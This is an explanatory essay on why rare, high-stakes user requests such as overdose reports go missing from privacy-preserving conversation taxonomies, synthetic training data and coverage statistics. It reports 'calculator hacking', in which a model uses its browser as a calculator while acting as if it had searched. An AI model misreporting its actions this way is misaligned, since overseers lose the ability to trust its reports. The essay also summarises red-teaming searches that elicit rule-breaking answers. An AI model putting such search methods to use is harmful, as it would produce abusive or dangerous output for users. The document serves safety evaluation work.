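Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio placed 94% of the conversations in a test collection in the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They chose 20 categories, such as financial planning and investment, and had a model invent narrower topics within each, then write 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without being given the categories. It then received the 20 names and matched each cluster to one of them.

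The categories in this test averaged nearly 1,000 conversations each. At the rate in the invented log, the expected number of overdose reports in the whole collection would be 0.4. Clio also received the names of the broad categories, so the test couldn't show whether it would have found a small category by itself.

Even on realistic data, average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a system handles rare requests. In a log of a million conversations, a system could put all 20 overdose reports in the wrong category, get everything else right, and score 99.998%. Tamkin and colleagues also had people check 5,904 assignments of real conversations to clusters, and about 3% of the conversations did not clearly belong where Clio had put them. This is a good result for studying common uses, but 3% of a million conversations is 30,000, and all 20 overdose reports could be among them.

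Tamkin and colleagues ran a second test with 19,488 conversations on harmful subjects in 18 categories, and accuracy fell to 84%. They attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to the model's evasiveness about these subjects, which may also have made the test conversations worse. When they let Clio name its own broad categories, the results were mostly sensible, but it put many geopolitics questions under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Geopolitics was one of the 20 large categories, so even a common topic can end up under a vague heading.

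### Why developers keep the thresholds

Thresholds protect people whom a summary might otherwise identify. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA*, using a local copy of Clio, that such summaries can leak private information. They argue that only formal guarantees offer enough protection.

In an audit of the three outside studies, privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published categories and failed. They did link one category to a popular open-source project, because the category's description contained phrases distinctive of that project. Anthropic does not count this as a breach, since it pointed to no particular person or organisation, but plans to raise its minimum counts "substantially" in response. Higher minimums will make the categories safer to publish but will also remove more of the rare ones.

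How small a group can be without risking people's privacy depends on the subject. Anthropic considers it much less worrying to narrow a category down to 20 real people if they like swimming than if they want advice on ending a relationship. Twenty people who have reported an overdose are surely closer to the second case. Requests about medical emergencies, violence at home or suicide are sensitive for much the same reasons that they are dangerous to answer badly, so the privacy case for hiding requests is strongest for those that a safety team most needs to know about.

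The conflict is less severe inside the company, where a small authorised team can work without minimum counts, as Anthropic's team does in its safety runs. The team could tell the people who write training data to include examples about overdoses, without sharing anything about the users. The conflict is also less severe when someone can name the danger without looking at the log, as when they add a keyword by hand.

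### Asking a model what is missing

SHIP relies on this second point to restore missing categories. At each step, Chen and colleagues allocate 90% of the privacy budget to discovering categories and 10% to adding missing ones. After discovery, they give a language model a description of the dataset, the parent category and the subcategories that passed the threshold, and ask it what other subcategories are likely to belong there. If the parent category is medicines, the answer might well include overdose.

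Another model then takes each conversation whose category was dropped and assigns it to a surviving or suggested category. SHIP recounts every category, adds fresh noise, and keeps those with a noisy count of at least 10. The cut-off can be this low because the model that suggests categories draws on its general knowledge and the categories that already passed, not directly on anyone's conversation. Chen and colleagues chose 10 to keep the list manageable.

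This is a big improvement for the overdose reports. A tenth of the budget gives noise three times as wide as in discovery, so σ in the single-list example rises from 10.5 to 31.5. If the model suggests an overdose category and all 20 reports go into it, the category survives about 62% of the time, compared with 0.035% in discovery.

However, a suggested category with no conversations in it survives about 38% of the time. With four attributes and three levels, the figures are 54% and 46%, both close to chance. Finding "overdose" on the final list would therefore be very weak evidence that anyone had reported one. This is a serious drawback for a study of how people use AI, but not for planning training data, because a developer should want examples of overdoses whether or not 20 people reported one last month. A developer planning training data could skip the second count and keep every suggestion.

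The repair can still fail in several ways. Each new category must be mutually exclusive with those that have passed, so the model may leave out "overdose" if "dosage" is already on the list. The new categories should cover "remaining meaningful aspects" of the subject, but the instructions don't mention danger. SHIP also reconsiders only the conversations whose category did not survive, so any overdose reports that the first model filed under "dosage" stay there even if "overdose" appears later.

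Rare requests can also be lost because SHIP merges synonyms only after categories have passed the threshold. If the first model divided 60 reports equally among "overdose", "poisoning" and "accidental ingestion", each group of 20 would miss a threshold of 56, though the combined group would pass. SHIP also never subdivides the "other" category, so conversations placed there get no further description.

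Chen and colleagues tested how well one could answer questions about a dataset from SHIP's output, such as what users mainly wanted and what kinds of answer they got. A model wrote a report from detailed labels for the conversations and broke it into statements. Recall was the share of these statements that a system's output supported. SHIP's recall was 85–89% on WildChat and 66–78% on SynChat, a set of 10,000 synthetic conversations with known labels. Urania's recall was at most 23% on either dataset.

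These results are good for the purpose, but SHIP could lose every category with fewer than 100 conversations and still support a typical statement, such as that information seeking accounts for about 43% of conversations. SynChat would suit a direct test of rare categories, because its creators chose the labels before a model wrote the conversations. They could include a few very small categories and count how many SHIP recovered, but they report no such test.

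Chen and colleagues also compared SHIP with a version that had no repair step. They measured how far the mix of categories in the output was from the mix in the original data, where lower is better. On WildChat, repair reduced the distance from 0.132 to 0.120 at the strictest privacy setting and from 0.122 to 0.118 at the loosest. On a set of financial complaints, the version without repair did better at the loosest setting (0.104 against 0.111), presumably because discovery already found most of what mattered. The measure weights each category by its size, so losing the overdose reports would hardly change it.

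The clearest evidence that the repair helps with less common requests is that the suggested categories held 32–38% of conversations at the most detailed level of the WildChat taxonomy, compared with at most 2.5% at the top level. At the strictest setting, the most detailed level had about 152 suggested categories for each attribute and about 30 discovered ones, so most of the fine detail came from general knowledge. Another 12–16% of conversations at that level were in "other" or "none", even with the loosest privacy setting.

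General knowledge is less useful when the danger comes from a combination of details. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues asked SHIP to record the sequence of topics in each conversation. One user went from programming to bookkeeping, chemistry, a legal document and history, and SHIP recorded only programming. Each topic was common, but few conversations contained that exact sequence, so it fell below the threshold. No model would have suggested it either. A question about an ordinary painkiller from somebody who mentioned liver disease ten messages earlier could be lost in the same way. A model could suggest that combination if someone asked it about risks, but there are too many combinations to list them all.

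## What a category label omits about the requests inside it

A request can also be lost inside a listed category. The medicines category in the invented log would easily pass a minimum count, but its label gives the subject of the conversations and not what is at stake in them.

### How much a topic tells about stakes

The law of total variance divides the variation in a quantity into a part within categories and a part between them. If Y is the stakes of a conversation and C is its category, then

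Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | C)] + Var(E[Y | C])

The variance in stakes across all requests is the average variance within categories plus the variance of the category averages. Somebody who knew only the average stakes in every category would know the variance of those averages but nothing about the variance within categories.

In the invented log, a bad answer does 10,000 units of harm if the request reports an overdose and one unit otherwise. Average harm is about 5 units in medicines and 1 in every other category. The total variance is about 2,000, of which differences between categories account for only 0.76, or 0.04%, and the rest is within medicines. Changing the 10,000-unit figure would not affect this percentage, because it would scale the variance between and within categories equally.

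When all the serious requests are in one category, the labels explain a share of the variation in seriousness roughly equal to the share of that category's requests that are serious. Here that share is one in 2,500, or 0.04%. To explain half the variation, a label would need to cover about as many overdose reports as other conversations. Topic labels rarely come close, because people ask about the same subject out of curiosity, for homework and in emergencies.

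The label is still informative, since it raises the chance of an overdose report from one in 50,000 to one in 2,500. But suppose a developer draws 1,000 requests at random from the medicines category to guide the writing of training examples. The expected number of overdose reports is 0.4, and the chance of getting none is

(1 − 1/2,500)^1,000 ≈ 0.67

If the developer drew from the whole log, the chance of getting none of the rare requests would be 98%. Even with a twentyfold improvement, the developer would get only ordinary medicine questions two times out of three.

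Real health conversations show a milder version of the same problem. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella labelled 15,555 of them by what the user wanted, such as general information, help with symptoms or fitness coaching. This label predicted whether a conversation would get a high-risk grade much better than the user's age or gender did. Cramér's V for the association was between 0.26 and 0.36, depending on the country. For a yes-or-no outcome, squaring V gives the share of variance that the labels explain, which is 7–13%, so about nine tenths of the variation was among conversations with the same label. Some of this must be noise in the grading, and the grades also depend on how well ChatGPT answered. But about a fifth of the conversations were high-risk, and labels would probably explain much less of the variation in something as rare as an overdose.

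The labelling method could also hide serious requests. Each conversation got the label that most of its messages had, but its safety grade came from its worst answer. A long conversation about diet with one alarming message would be labelled as diet. When the labelling model disagreed with a human, it often assigned general health information, the label with the lowest high-risk rate, where the human chose something more specific.

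The risk of a request sometimes depends on facts that are not in the conversation, and a label based on that conversation alone cannot reflect them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella regraded 5,657 conversations using what the same users had revealed in earlier ones. About a quarter of those that had seemed low-risk became high-risk. Fitness conversations changed most, with the high-risk share rising from 28–38% to 55–68%, because advice on fasting or lifting weights that suits a healthy adult can injure somebody with an ulcer or a recent operation. These conversations were riskier than average even before the regrading.

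### What later steps can restore

A developer who keeps only the labels can't get the lost detail back by processing them further. This follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality, which Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply to training on synthetic data. For a category list, let X be the stakes of the requests in the log, D the labels, and Z anything that a developer makes from the labels alone. Then

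I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The medicines label does better by this measure than by variance. It removes about a quarter of the uncertainty about which conversations are overdose reports, mainly by ruling out the 950,000 conversations on other subjects. The label omits the information needed to remove the other three quarters, and the developer can't recover it by prompting the writing model differently.

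The limit rises if the developer has an outside source of information, S:

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D) + I(X; S | D)

The added term is the information S provides about X beyond what the labels provide. S could be a pharmacist, a poisons manual or a language model trained on text about overdoses. Randomness doesn't count as S because, as Li and colleagues point out, sampling more varied outputs only supplies more candidates, and something else has to pick out the useful ones. Asking for more varied questions about medicines might produce an overdose report, but the developer would still need another way to recognize it as the one to keep.

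Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026) prove a related result in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*. If synthetic data depends only on a sample, adding it to the sample gives no further information about an unknown quantity, such as the true rate of overdose reports. A developer could generate a million requests from the word "medicines" and know no more about how often users report overdoses. But designers can use synthetic data to teach a model something they already know. For instance, rotated copies of photographs can teach it that an upside-down picture of the sky still shows the sky.

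*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training* (2024) defines the information gain of synthetic data as what the writing model adds to its prompt, and attributes this gain to the model's prior knowledge. Such a model could write a plausible overdose report from the label "medicines", but neither the label nor the model's prior knowledge includes how the 20 people in this log described what had happened.

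The missing detail matters for checking synthetic examples as well as for writing them. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably tell whether synthetic data has helped without some real data from the situation of interest. A few hundred real cases may be enough for a check when training would take thousands. Twenty overdose reports would allow only a weak check, but a developer who kept only the labels would have no real reports to check against.

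### Looking for categories where models fail

Developers can search for the kinds of request that a model answers badly, instead of counting what users ask. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, do this for ordinary requests that lead a model to break a rule of conduct. Red-teaming means deliberately looking for a system's failures. They argue that fixed sets of test questions are too small to catch rare failures, and that programs that optimise the exact wording of a prompt tend to find text no real user would type. They instead search for categories, each a short list of features that many different requests can fit. The features may include language, format and tone as well as topic.

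They collected 1.4 million requests from public datasets, about half of them from WildChat, and had a model describe each request by ten features. They then trained one model to propose realistic categories and another to write realistic requests for a given category. For each category they score, the second model writes 16 requests, the model under test answers them, and another model rates how badly each answer breaks the rule. The category's score is the average of these ratings.

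One search method uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories, so that it gradually proposes more that score highly. The other keeps the five requests with the worst answers so far and asks a language model what they have in common. The reply becomes a new category with five features. The program then tries requests that have only some of these features, adds a few from random categories, and again keeps the five with the worst answers. Each search soon settles on one kind of request, so 15 run in parallel.

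The rules are 12 principles from an earlier version of Claude's constitution. Among other things, they forbid racism, sexism, abuse, support for illegal activity, and claims to have a body or a childhood. Rahn and colleagues tested seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 30B, GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. All are now more than a year old.

In the main comparison, each search could send up to 102,400 requests to the model under test. ChatGPT received about that many messages every three or four seconds in June 2025. As a baseline, Rahn and colleagues sent the same number of requests from random categories, which imitates ordinary use. The table gives the average score of the best category found for Llama under five of the principles. Higher scores mean worse violations, and scores are comparable only within a row.

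| Principle | Random categories | Reinforcement learning | Repeated search from the worst five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No advocacy of AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| No sexism | −0.92 | 8.85 | 6.91 |
| No religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| No support for illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| No support for unethical behaviour | −1.31 | 2.10 | 0.89 |

Both methods beat random categories on all 12 principles for Llama, and on every principle tested for Gemma, Qwen and GPT-4.1 Mini. Reinforcement learning usually did slightly better, but the other method found bad categories with fewer requests.

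These scores are not failure rates, and the comparison allowed requests that openly asked for bad behaviour. Under the rule against abuse, for example, both methods found categories of requests that demanded insults, so insulting replies were unsurprising. To find failures on innocent requests, Rahn and colleagues added a filter that gave the lowest score to any request that asked for a violation too plainly.

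The filtered searches found some strange failures. GPT-4.1 Mini recommended illegal weapons to people who asked what would be useful in prison. Claude Opus 4.1 suggested serious crimes as business ideas in an unofficial but legal part of the car trade. When users asked in Chinese for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote about its childhood in China. A topic taxonomy might put the last two kinds of request under business ideas and essay writing, along with many requests that the models handle well.

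### Failures that depend on several features

Rahn and colleagues tested whether the failures depended on the whole combination of features. In one category, users asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in Russian for a set number of drawbacks of Paris from a tourist's point of view. The model portrayed migrants as a problem in 29% of its answers. The researchers then changed one feature at a time, trying five alternatives for each, such as another language, another city or local residents instead of tourists. All 20 changes lowered the rate.

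They also removed features one by one from the Spring Festival category, each time dropping the one that mattered least. As they did, Claude Sonnet 4 claimed less often to have a family and a past. The last feature left was the festival itself, so the topic mattered most in this case, but the failure was more common when requests also matched the category's language, length and style.

This suggests that combinations matter. However, the search picked these categories because they scored so highly, so we should expect most changes to lower the rate somewhat. The researchers ran such tests on only a few categories, and they don't report how often real users make each kind of request. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced categories with ten or more features, and these categories may describe almost no one.

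*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation, which Rahn and colleagues suspect applies to their own results. Developers assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour, and models also learn accidental features of each collection. In the published training data of Tülu 3, an open model, "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses are in one collection of coding exercises. Tülu 3 sometimes responds to formal language with code that nobody asked for.

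Murray and colleagues also tested this directly by rewriting 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for very short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%, while a comparison model trained on other data barely changed.

The same kind of mistake can affect an urgent request. Murray and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could treat a parent's message about having accidentally locked a child in a room as a riddle. The label "parenting" would be correct for that message, but it would omit the wording that caused the wrong response. A model might also handle an overdose report well in plain English but badly when it looks like a dose calculation. A developer who knew only the topic would have no reason to test both phrasings.

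### Crossing topic with severity

The obvious remedy is to label severity as well as topic. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge medical urgency, uses four levels: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24–48 hours, or go to an emergency department now. Combining these levels with the topic labels would create a cell for medicine conversations labeled as emergencies. Suppose a model put 100 conversations in that cell, including all 20 overdose reports and 80 false alarms. The labels would then explain about a fifth of the variation in stakes instead of 0.04%, and a random sample of ten requests from the cell would include at least one overdose report about 90% of the time.

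*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) shows that severity labels are practical on a large private log. The study used Clio to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of the three severe ratings, but it appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Potential for distortion was concentrated in areas such as relationships and health, so labelling both topic and severity revealed more than either label would have alone.

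The cost is that the number of cells multiplies while the number of conversations stays the same. This is what happens to the invented log of a million conversations:

| Labels | Cells | Average conversations per cell |
|---|---:|---:|
| 200 topics | 200 | 5,000 |
| Topics × 4 levels of urgency | 800 | 1,250 |
| Topics × urgency × 10 languages | 8,000 | 125 |
| Topics × urgency × languages × 5 formats | 40,000 | 25 |

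In the last row, even an average cell would fall below a minimum count of 50. The overdose reports become sparse much sooner, since 20 of them spread evenly over ten languages leave two in each. Sharma and colleagues' much larger sample would have the same problem, because at a rate of one in 1,000 it would contain 1,500 severe cases, or an average of seven or eight for each of 200 topics.

No list could include every combination of features that might matter. Murray and colleagues sorted the features of requests in Tülu 3's training data into 25,000 groups, which can form about 312 million pairs and 2.6 trillion sets of three. The sets of three far outnumber the messages ChatGPT received in a day. Most combinations would be empty or absurd, so it makes sense to search for the bad ones, as Rahn and colleagues do, instead of counting them all.

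A developer could publish topics and severity as two separate lists, which would take 204 cells instead of 800. Overdoses would then share one large emergency category with chest pains and allergic reactions, but readers could no longer tell which topics the emergencies came from.

Severity is also harder to label than topic. A model has to judge it from the conversation, before a summary removes the details. Even the whole conversation may not be enough, as the fitness conversations showed. *AcuityBench* sets aside a class of borderline cases in which doctors could defend either of two neighbouring levels.

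For planning training data, though, the cells don't need to contain real conversations. A developer can write out the grid of 200 topics and four levels of urgency by hand and commission ten examples for each cell that makes sense, for a total of at most 8,000. The grid would miss combinations that nobody thought to include, and few people would have thought to test what a model writes about Paris in Russian.

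## What a sample can say about kinds of request it never contained

Nobody can list every dangerous kind of request in advance, but a developer can draw a sample from the log and work out how much it probably missed. A coverage guarantee is a claim, made at a given confidence level, about how much of the request distribution a dataset represents. Some guarantees hold for any distribution. They limit how common the missing requests can be, but not how much harm a bad answer to one could do.

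### Samples without a single case

If a kind of request has prevalence p, one random draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n

In the invented log, 2 in every 100,000 requests are overdose reports. A sample of 10,000 requests would contain none about 82% of the time, and a sample of 100,000 about 14% of the time.

A developer doesn't know p and has to reason backwards from a sample with no cases. The largest p that leaves a 5% chance of such a sample solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p the left side is close to e^(−pn), and −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, so the 95% upper limit is

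p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a developer who finds no overdose reports in 10,000 draws can be 95% confident that there are no more than 300 per million requests, which is 15 times the true rate. To lower that limit to the true rate of 20 per million, the developer would need 150,000 draws without a case. But a sample that large would contain three overdose reports on average, so the developer would be far more likely to find at least one than none.

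The rule assumes that whoever checks the sample recognises every case. If a grading model catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.

That limit also applies only to one kind of request, named beforehand. A slightly weaker limit covers all kinds at once. At most 1/t kinds can have a prevalence of t or more, because prevalences can't add up to more than 1. The chance that a sample of n draws misses at least one of these kinds is therefore at most (1/t) × (1 − t)^n. With 10,000 draws, this is below 5% when t is one in 1,000, so the developer can be 95% confident that every kind missing from the sample is rarer than one in 1,000, however many kinds there are. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) constructs intervals that also don't widen with the number of kinds, and shows that they can hardly be narrowed.

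### Missing mass

Kinds of request that are individually very rare can together make up a large share of all requests. The missing mass is the total probability of all the kinds that did not appear in the sample. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the sample during the Second World War, as McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*. The German navy's Enigma keys included three-letter sequences that people picked from a book. The book tended to fall open at the same pages, so some sequences recurred, and Turing wanted to know how likely the next one was to be a repeat. I. J. Good, a wartime colleague, published the method in 1953 with Turing's permission.

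The Good–Turing estimate is

missing mass ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ sample size

Any request in the sample can be treated as if it came after all the others. It would then be of a new kind exactly when its kind occurs only once in the full sample. The share of such requests is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next request will be of a new kind.

The algebra is short. The expected missing mass, which Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy*, writes as a sum over kinds, is

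Σ p(1 − p)^n

or each kind's probability times the chance that the sample misses it. The expected number of kinds seen once is Σ np(1 − p)^(n−1), because any of the n draws can be the one that finds the kind. Dividing by n gives Σ p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the expected missing mass of a sample one request smaller. McAllester and Schapire show that the estimate is too high by at most 1/n on average.

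Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 requests into fine-grained kinds and finds that 100 of those kinds occur only once. The estimated missing mass is 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%, so the estimated coverage is 99%.

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong for the one sample a developer has. McAllester and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

missing mass ≤ (kinds seen once ÷ n) + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) ÷ n)

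This holds for every distribution. With δ at 5%, the error term is about 9.2 divided by the square root of n:

| Sample size | Error term | Multiple of the overdose prevalence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 9.2% | 4,600 |
| 1 million | 0.92% | 460 |
| 100 million | 0.092% | 46 |
| 213 billion | 0.002% | 1 |

In the example, the developer could conclude only that the missing mass is below about 10%. Reducing the error term to the prevalence of overdose reports would take a sample of 213 billion requests, which is equal to all ChatGPT messages over 82 days at the June 2025 rate.

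Better mathematics can narrow the limit (Mourtada derives a newer one), but it can't make a small sample informative about something so rare. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme* (2014) notes that, without assumptions about the distribution, the Good–Turing estimate may not become accurate relative to the missing mass, even as the sample grows. For example, suppose overdoses were the only kind rare enough for a sample of 10,000 to miss. If the sample contained no overdose report, the estimate would be zero and the true missing mass 0.002%. If it contained exactly one, the estimate would be 0.01% and the true missing mass zero, because no kind would be missing. These errors would hardly matter to somebody estimating a missing mass of 1%, but they are at least as large as the whole overdose category.

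### What counts as a kind

A coverage figure is meaningless without the definitions of its categories, because a developer can get almost any figure by changing them. With 200 broad topics, a sample of 10,000 messages would probably contain every topic many times, and the estimated missing mass would be zero. If only identical messages counted as the same kind, nearly every message would be unique, and the estimated missing mass would be close to 100%.

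In *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, Yi (2026) studies a compromise that treats similar requests as matches. The developer fixes a rule for similarity in advance, then estimates how likely a new request is to resemble one that occurred, for example, exactly once. The estimate again comes from removing one request at a time and comparing it with the rest. Yi proves that overlap between groups of similar requests increases the worst-case error by at most a constant factor compared with exact matching. For requests seen once in a sample of 10,000, the mean squared error is at most 0.0024, so the typical error is at most about five percentage points.

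Counting a request as covered when it resembles one in the sample is useful because people rarely repeat each other word for word. This method concerns requests similar to those that did appear, so it doesn't estimate the missing mass itself. But a rule that treats an overdose report as similar to a question about dosage would count the report as covered, which is the same error that clustering produces.

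### How many kinds are missing

A sample can give a lower limit on the number of missing kinds. The statistician Anne Chao's version uses the number of kinds seen once, f₁, and the number seen twice, f₂:

missing kinds ≥ about f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

If 100 kinds of request occurred once in a sample and 50 occurred twice, at least about 100 other kinds are missing from it. This lower bound comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which relates the expected numbers of kinds seen zero times, once and twice. The bound is close to the true number when the rare kinds are about equally common, but the true number can be far higher when their frequencies differ a lot.

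No formula gives a reliable upper limit on the number of kinds of request a sample missed. If the log also contained a million other kinds, each with a prevalence of one in a trillion, together they would make up one request in a million. A sample of 10,000 would have only a 1% chance of containing any of them. In the other 99% of cases, the sample would look the same whether these kinds existed or not.

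It is easier to put an upper limit on how many new kinds will appear soon. Each new kind must appear in at least one request, so if the missing mass is 1%, another 10,000 requests will bring at most 100 new kinds on average. Mourtada shows that the expected number is usually not much below this limit, apart from constant factors. A developer can use this to decide whether reading more requests is worthwhile. But a service that handles billions of messages a day will soon receive kinds of request that a second sample of 10,000 would almost certainly miss.

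### Coverage weighted by harm

The more serious objection is that missing mass weights each kind of request by its frequency. In the log of a million conversations, a missing mass of 1% is 10,000 conversations and one of 0.01% is 100, and either could include all 20 overdose reports. Coverage of 99%, or even 99.99%, can therefore miss every severe case.

A measure that took harm into account would be

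severity-weighted coverage = Σ p × h over kinds seen ÷ Σ p × h over all kinds

where h is the expected harm from one request of that kind, that is, the harm of a bad answer times the chance of getting one. With the failure rate of 1% assumed earlier, the invented log has a total expected harm of 12,000 units. If the 10,000 missing conversations are all ordinary ones, they account for 100 units, and severity-weighted coverage is 99.2%. If they include the overdose reports, they account for about 2,100 units, and it is 82.5%. Ordinary coverage is 99% in both cases.

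Good–Turing extends to this measure. The sum of h over every kind seen once, divided by the sample size, estimates the missing harm and is nearly right on average. The closest published precedent is *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012), which counts only items in a chosen set of interesting ones. A developer could make emergencies the interesting set. If three kinds of emergency each occurred once among 10,000 requests, unseen kinds of emergency would make up an estimated 0.03% of requests.

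However, estimates of missing harm vary widely between samples when a few rare kinds of request do most of the harm. Suppose, leaving failure rates aside, that a bad answer about an overdose does 10,000 units of harm. In 82% of samples of 10,000 requests, overdoses never appear and add nothing to the estimate, although the sample has missed 0.2 units of harm per request. In another 16%, they appear once and add 1 unit per request to the estimate, when the correct addition is zero because the sample already contains them.

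A confidence limit on missing harm must also allow for the worst case, in which all the missing mass is the most harmful kind of request possible. With a missing mass of up to 10% and a maximum harm of 10,000 units, the limit is about 1,000 units per request, while the true average harm over all requests, seen and unseen, is 1.2 units.

To get a useful estimate of the harm from unseen kinds of request, a developer has to make assumptions that the sample can't support. One is a maximum for the harm that an unseen kind could do. Another is a connection between rarity and severity, for example that unseen kinds are about as harmful as those seen once. Someone must also be able to judge how severe each kind is, and severity must not vary much within a kind, though within topic categories it usually does. Sampling likely emergencies more heavily than other requests makes the estimate vary less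 between samples, but it requires some idea of where those emergencies occur.

A cruder approach needs fewer assumptions. The developer treats all emergencies as one kind and applies the rule of three. If a reviewer reads 10,000 random requests and finds no emergency, the upper limit on the rate of all emergencies together is 300 per million requests. This includes emergencies nobody had thought of, provided the reviewer would have recognised them.

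### Coverage figures in practice

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, present AdaMAST, a system that reads records of an AI agent's work and builds a taxonomy of the ways it fails. Before the taxonomy is used, four language models test it by labelling the same five held-out records. To pass, the taxonomy needs a coverage of at least 0.70, and the models' labels need a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the taxonomy fails, AdaMAST merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again, for up to five rounds.

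If coverage means the share of observed failures that fit some category, a floor of 0.70 allows up to 30% of them to fit none. Coverage also doesn't measure failures that did not occur in the five records. A kind of failure absent from all five could still affect up to 45% of the agent's runs, found by solving (1 − p)^5 = 0.05 exactly because 3/n is too rough for samples this small. With 25 records, the limit would still be 11%.

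Stopping at the first success makes passing even easier. If true coverage is 60% and each round finds ten failures, a single round would reach the floor 38% of the time, but at least one of five rounds would reach it 91% of the time. These figures leave out the agreement test and any improvements between rounds.

These limits don't make AdaMAST a bad tool for finding an agent's common faults. Cemri and colleagues say that passing shows only that models can apply the categories consistently. They check correctness separately against experts' labels, which AdaMAST's categories matched better than a hand-written list did. But anyone who read "coverage of at least 0.70" as a safety guarantee would be badly misled.

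In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take real conversations, have a new model write the next answer, and search the results for misbehaviour. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in use, they registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. The hypothesis is about the model's behaviour, but the same statistics apply to users' requests.

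They assumed that their audit would catch every new kind of behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample, and they set a maximum for the number of new kinds. Requiring ten occurrences instead of one takes a much larger sample. For a 95% chance of at least one occurrence, the expected number must be about three (the rule of three). For a 95% chance of at least ten, it must be about 16. To keep the risk of missing any of ten possible new kinds to 5%, the expected number must be about 20 for each kind.

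The audit of GPT-5.4's conversations found nothing new, as the hypothesis predicted. How informative this is depends on whether the audit catches everything that occurs ten times. The only evidence that it does is one behaviour called calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The audit would have found this before GPT-5.1's release, but the behaviour was fairly common, and Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited. The claim also covers only the conversations they could sample, which excluded temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and conversations from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models.

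OpenAI's summary, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), states that the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Overdose reports, at one in 50,000, are common enough to measure. But if the model answers 1% of them badly, a bad answer occurs only once in five million conversations, far too rarely for the method to measure. OpenAI recommends adversarial testing and other targeted work for such cases.

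### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures discards useful information, because a request that got a good answer may have come close to getting a bad one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near misses to predict failures at a much larger scale. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so every request has what they call an elicitation probability, the chance that an answer will show the behaviour in question. A test of 1,000 requests might produce no failures and still include several requests with an elicitation probability of 1%.

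Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reason to expect that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score will fall along a straight line as the score rises. The line is fitted to the ten highest scores in the test and extended to rarer requests.

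In an invented example, one request in 100 scores above −2, and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. Each tenfold increase in rarity therefore adds 0.5:

| Share of requests | Score exceeded | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 0.0 | 37% | Forecast |

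In a test of 1,000 requests, probably none would get a bad answer much more than 1% of the time, but the developer would expect at least one of a million requests to get a bad answer more than a third of the time.

To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, 100,000 for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest probability that any single request among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit harmful output. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. In most of these tests, they saved computation by measuring only the probability of one particular harmful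 sentence or keyword. In a smaller test with full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50% three times out of four.

These are good results for a method that needs so few resources, and a tenfold error is tolerable when the alternative is no estimate. But Jones and colleagues assume that the test and the deployment draw requests from the same distribution, and they did not test beyond a thousandfold increase in scale. A line through ten points is also sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test.

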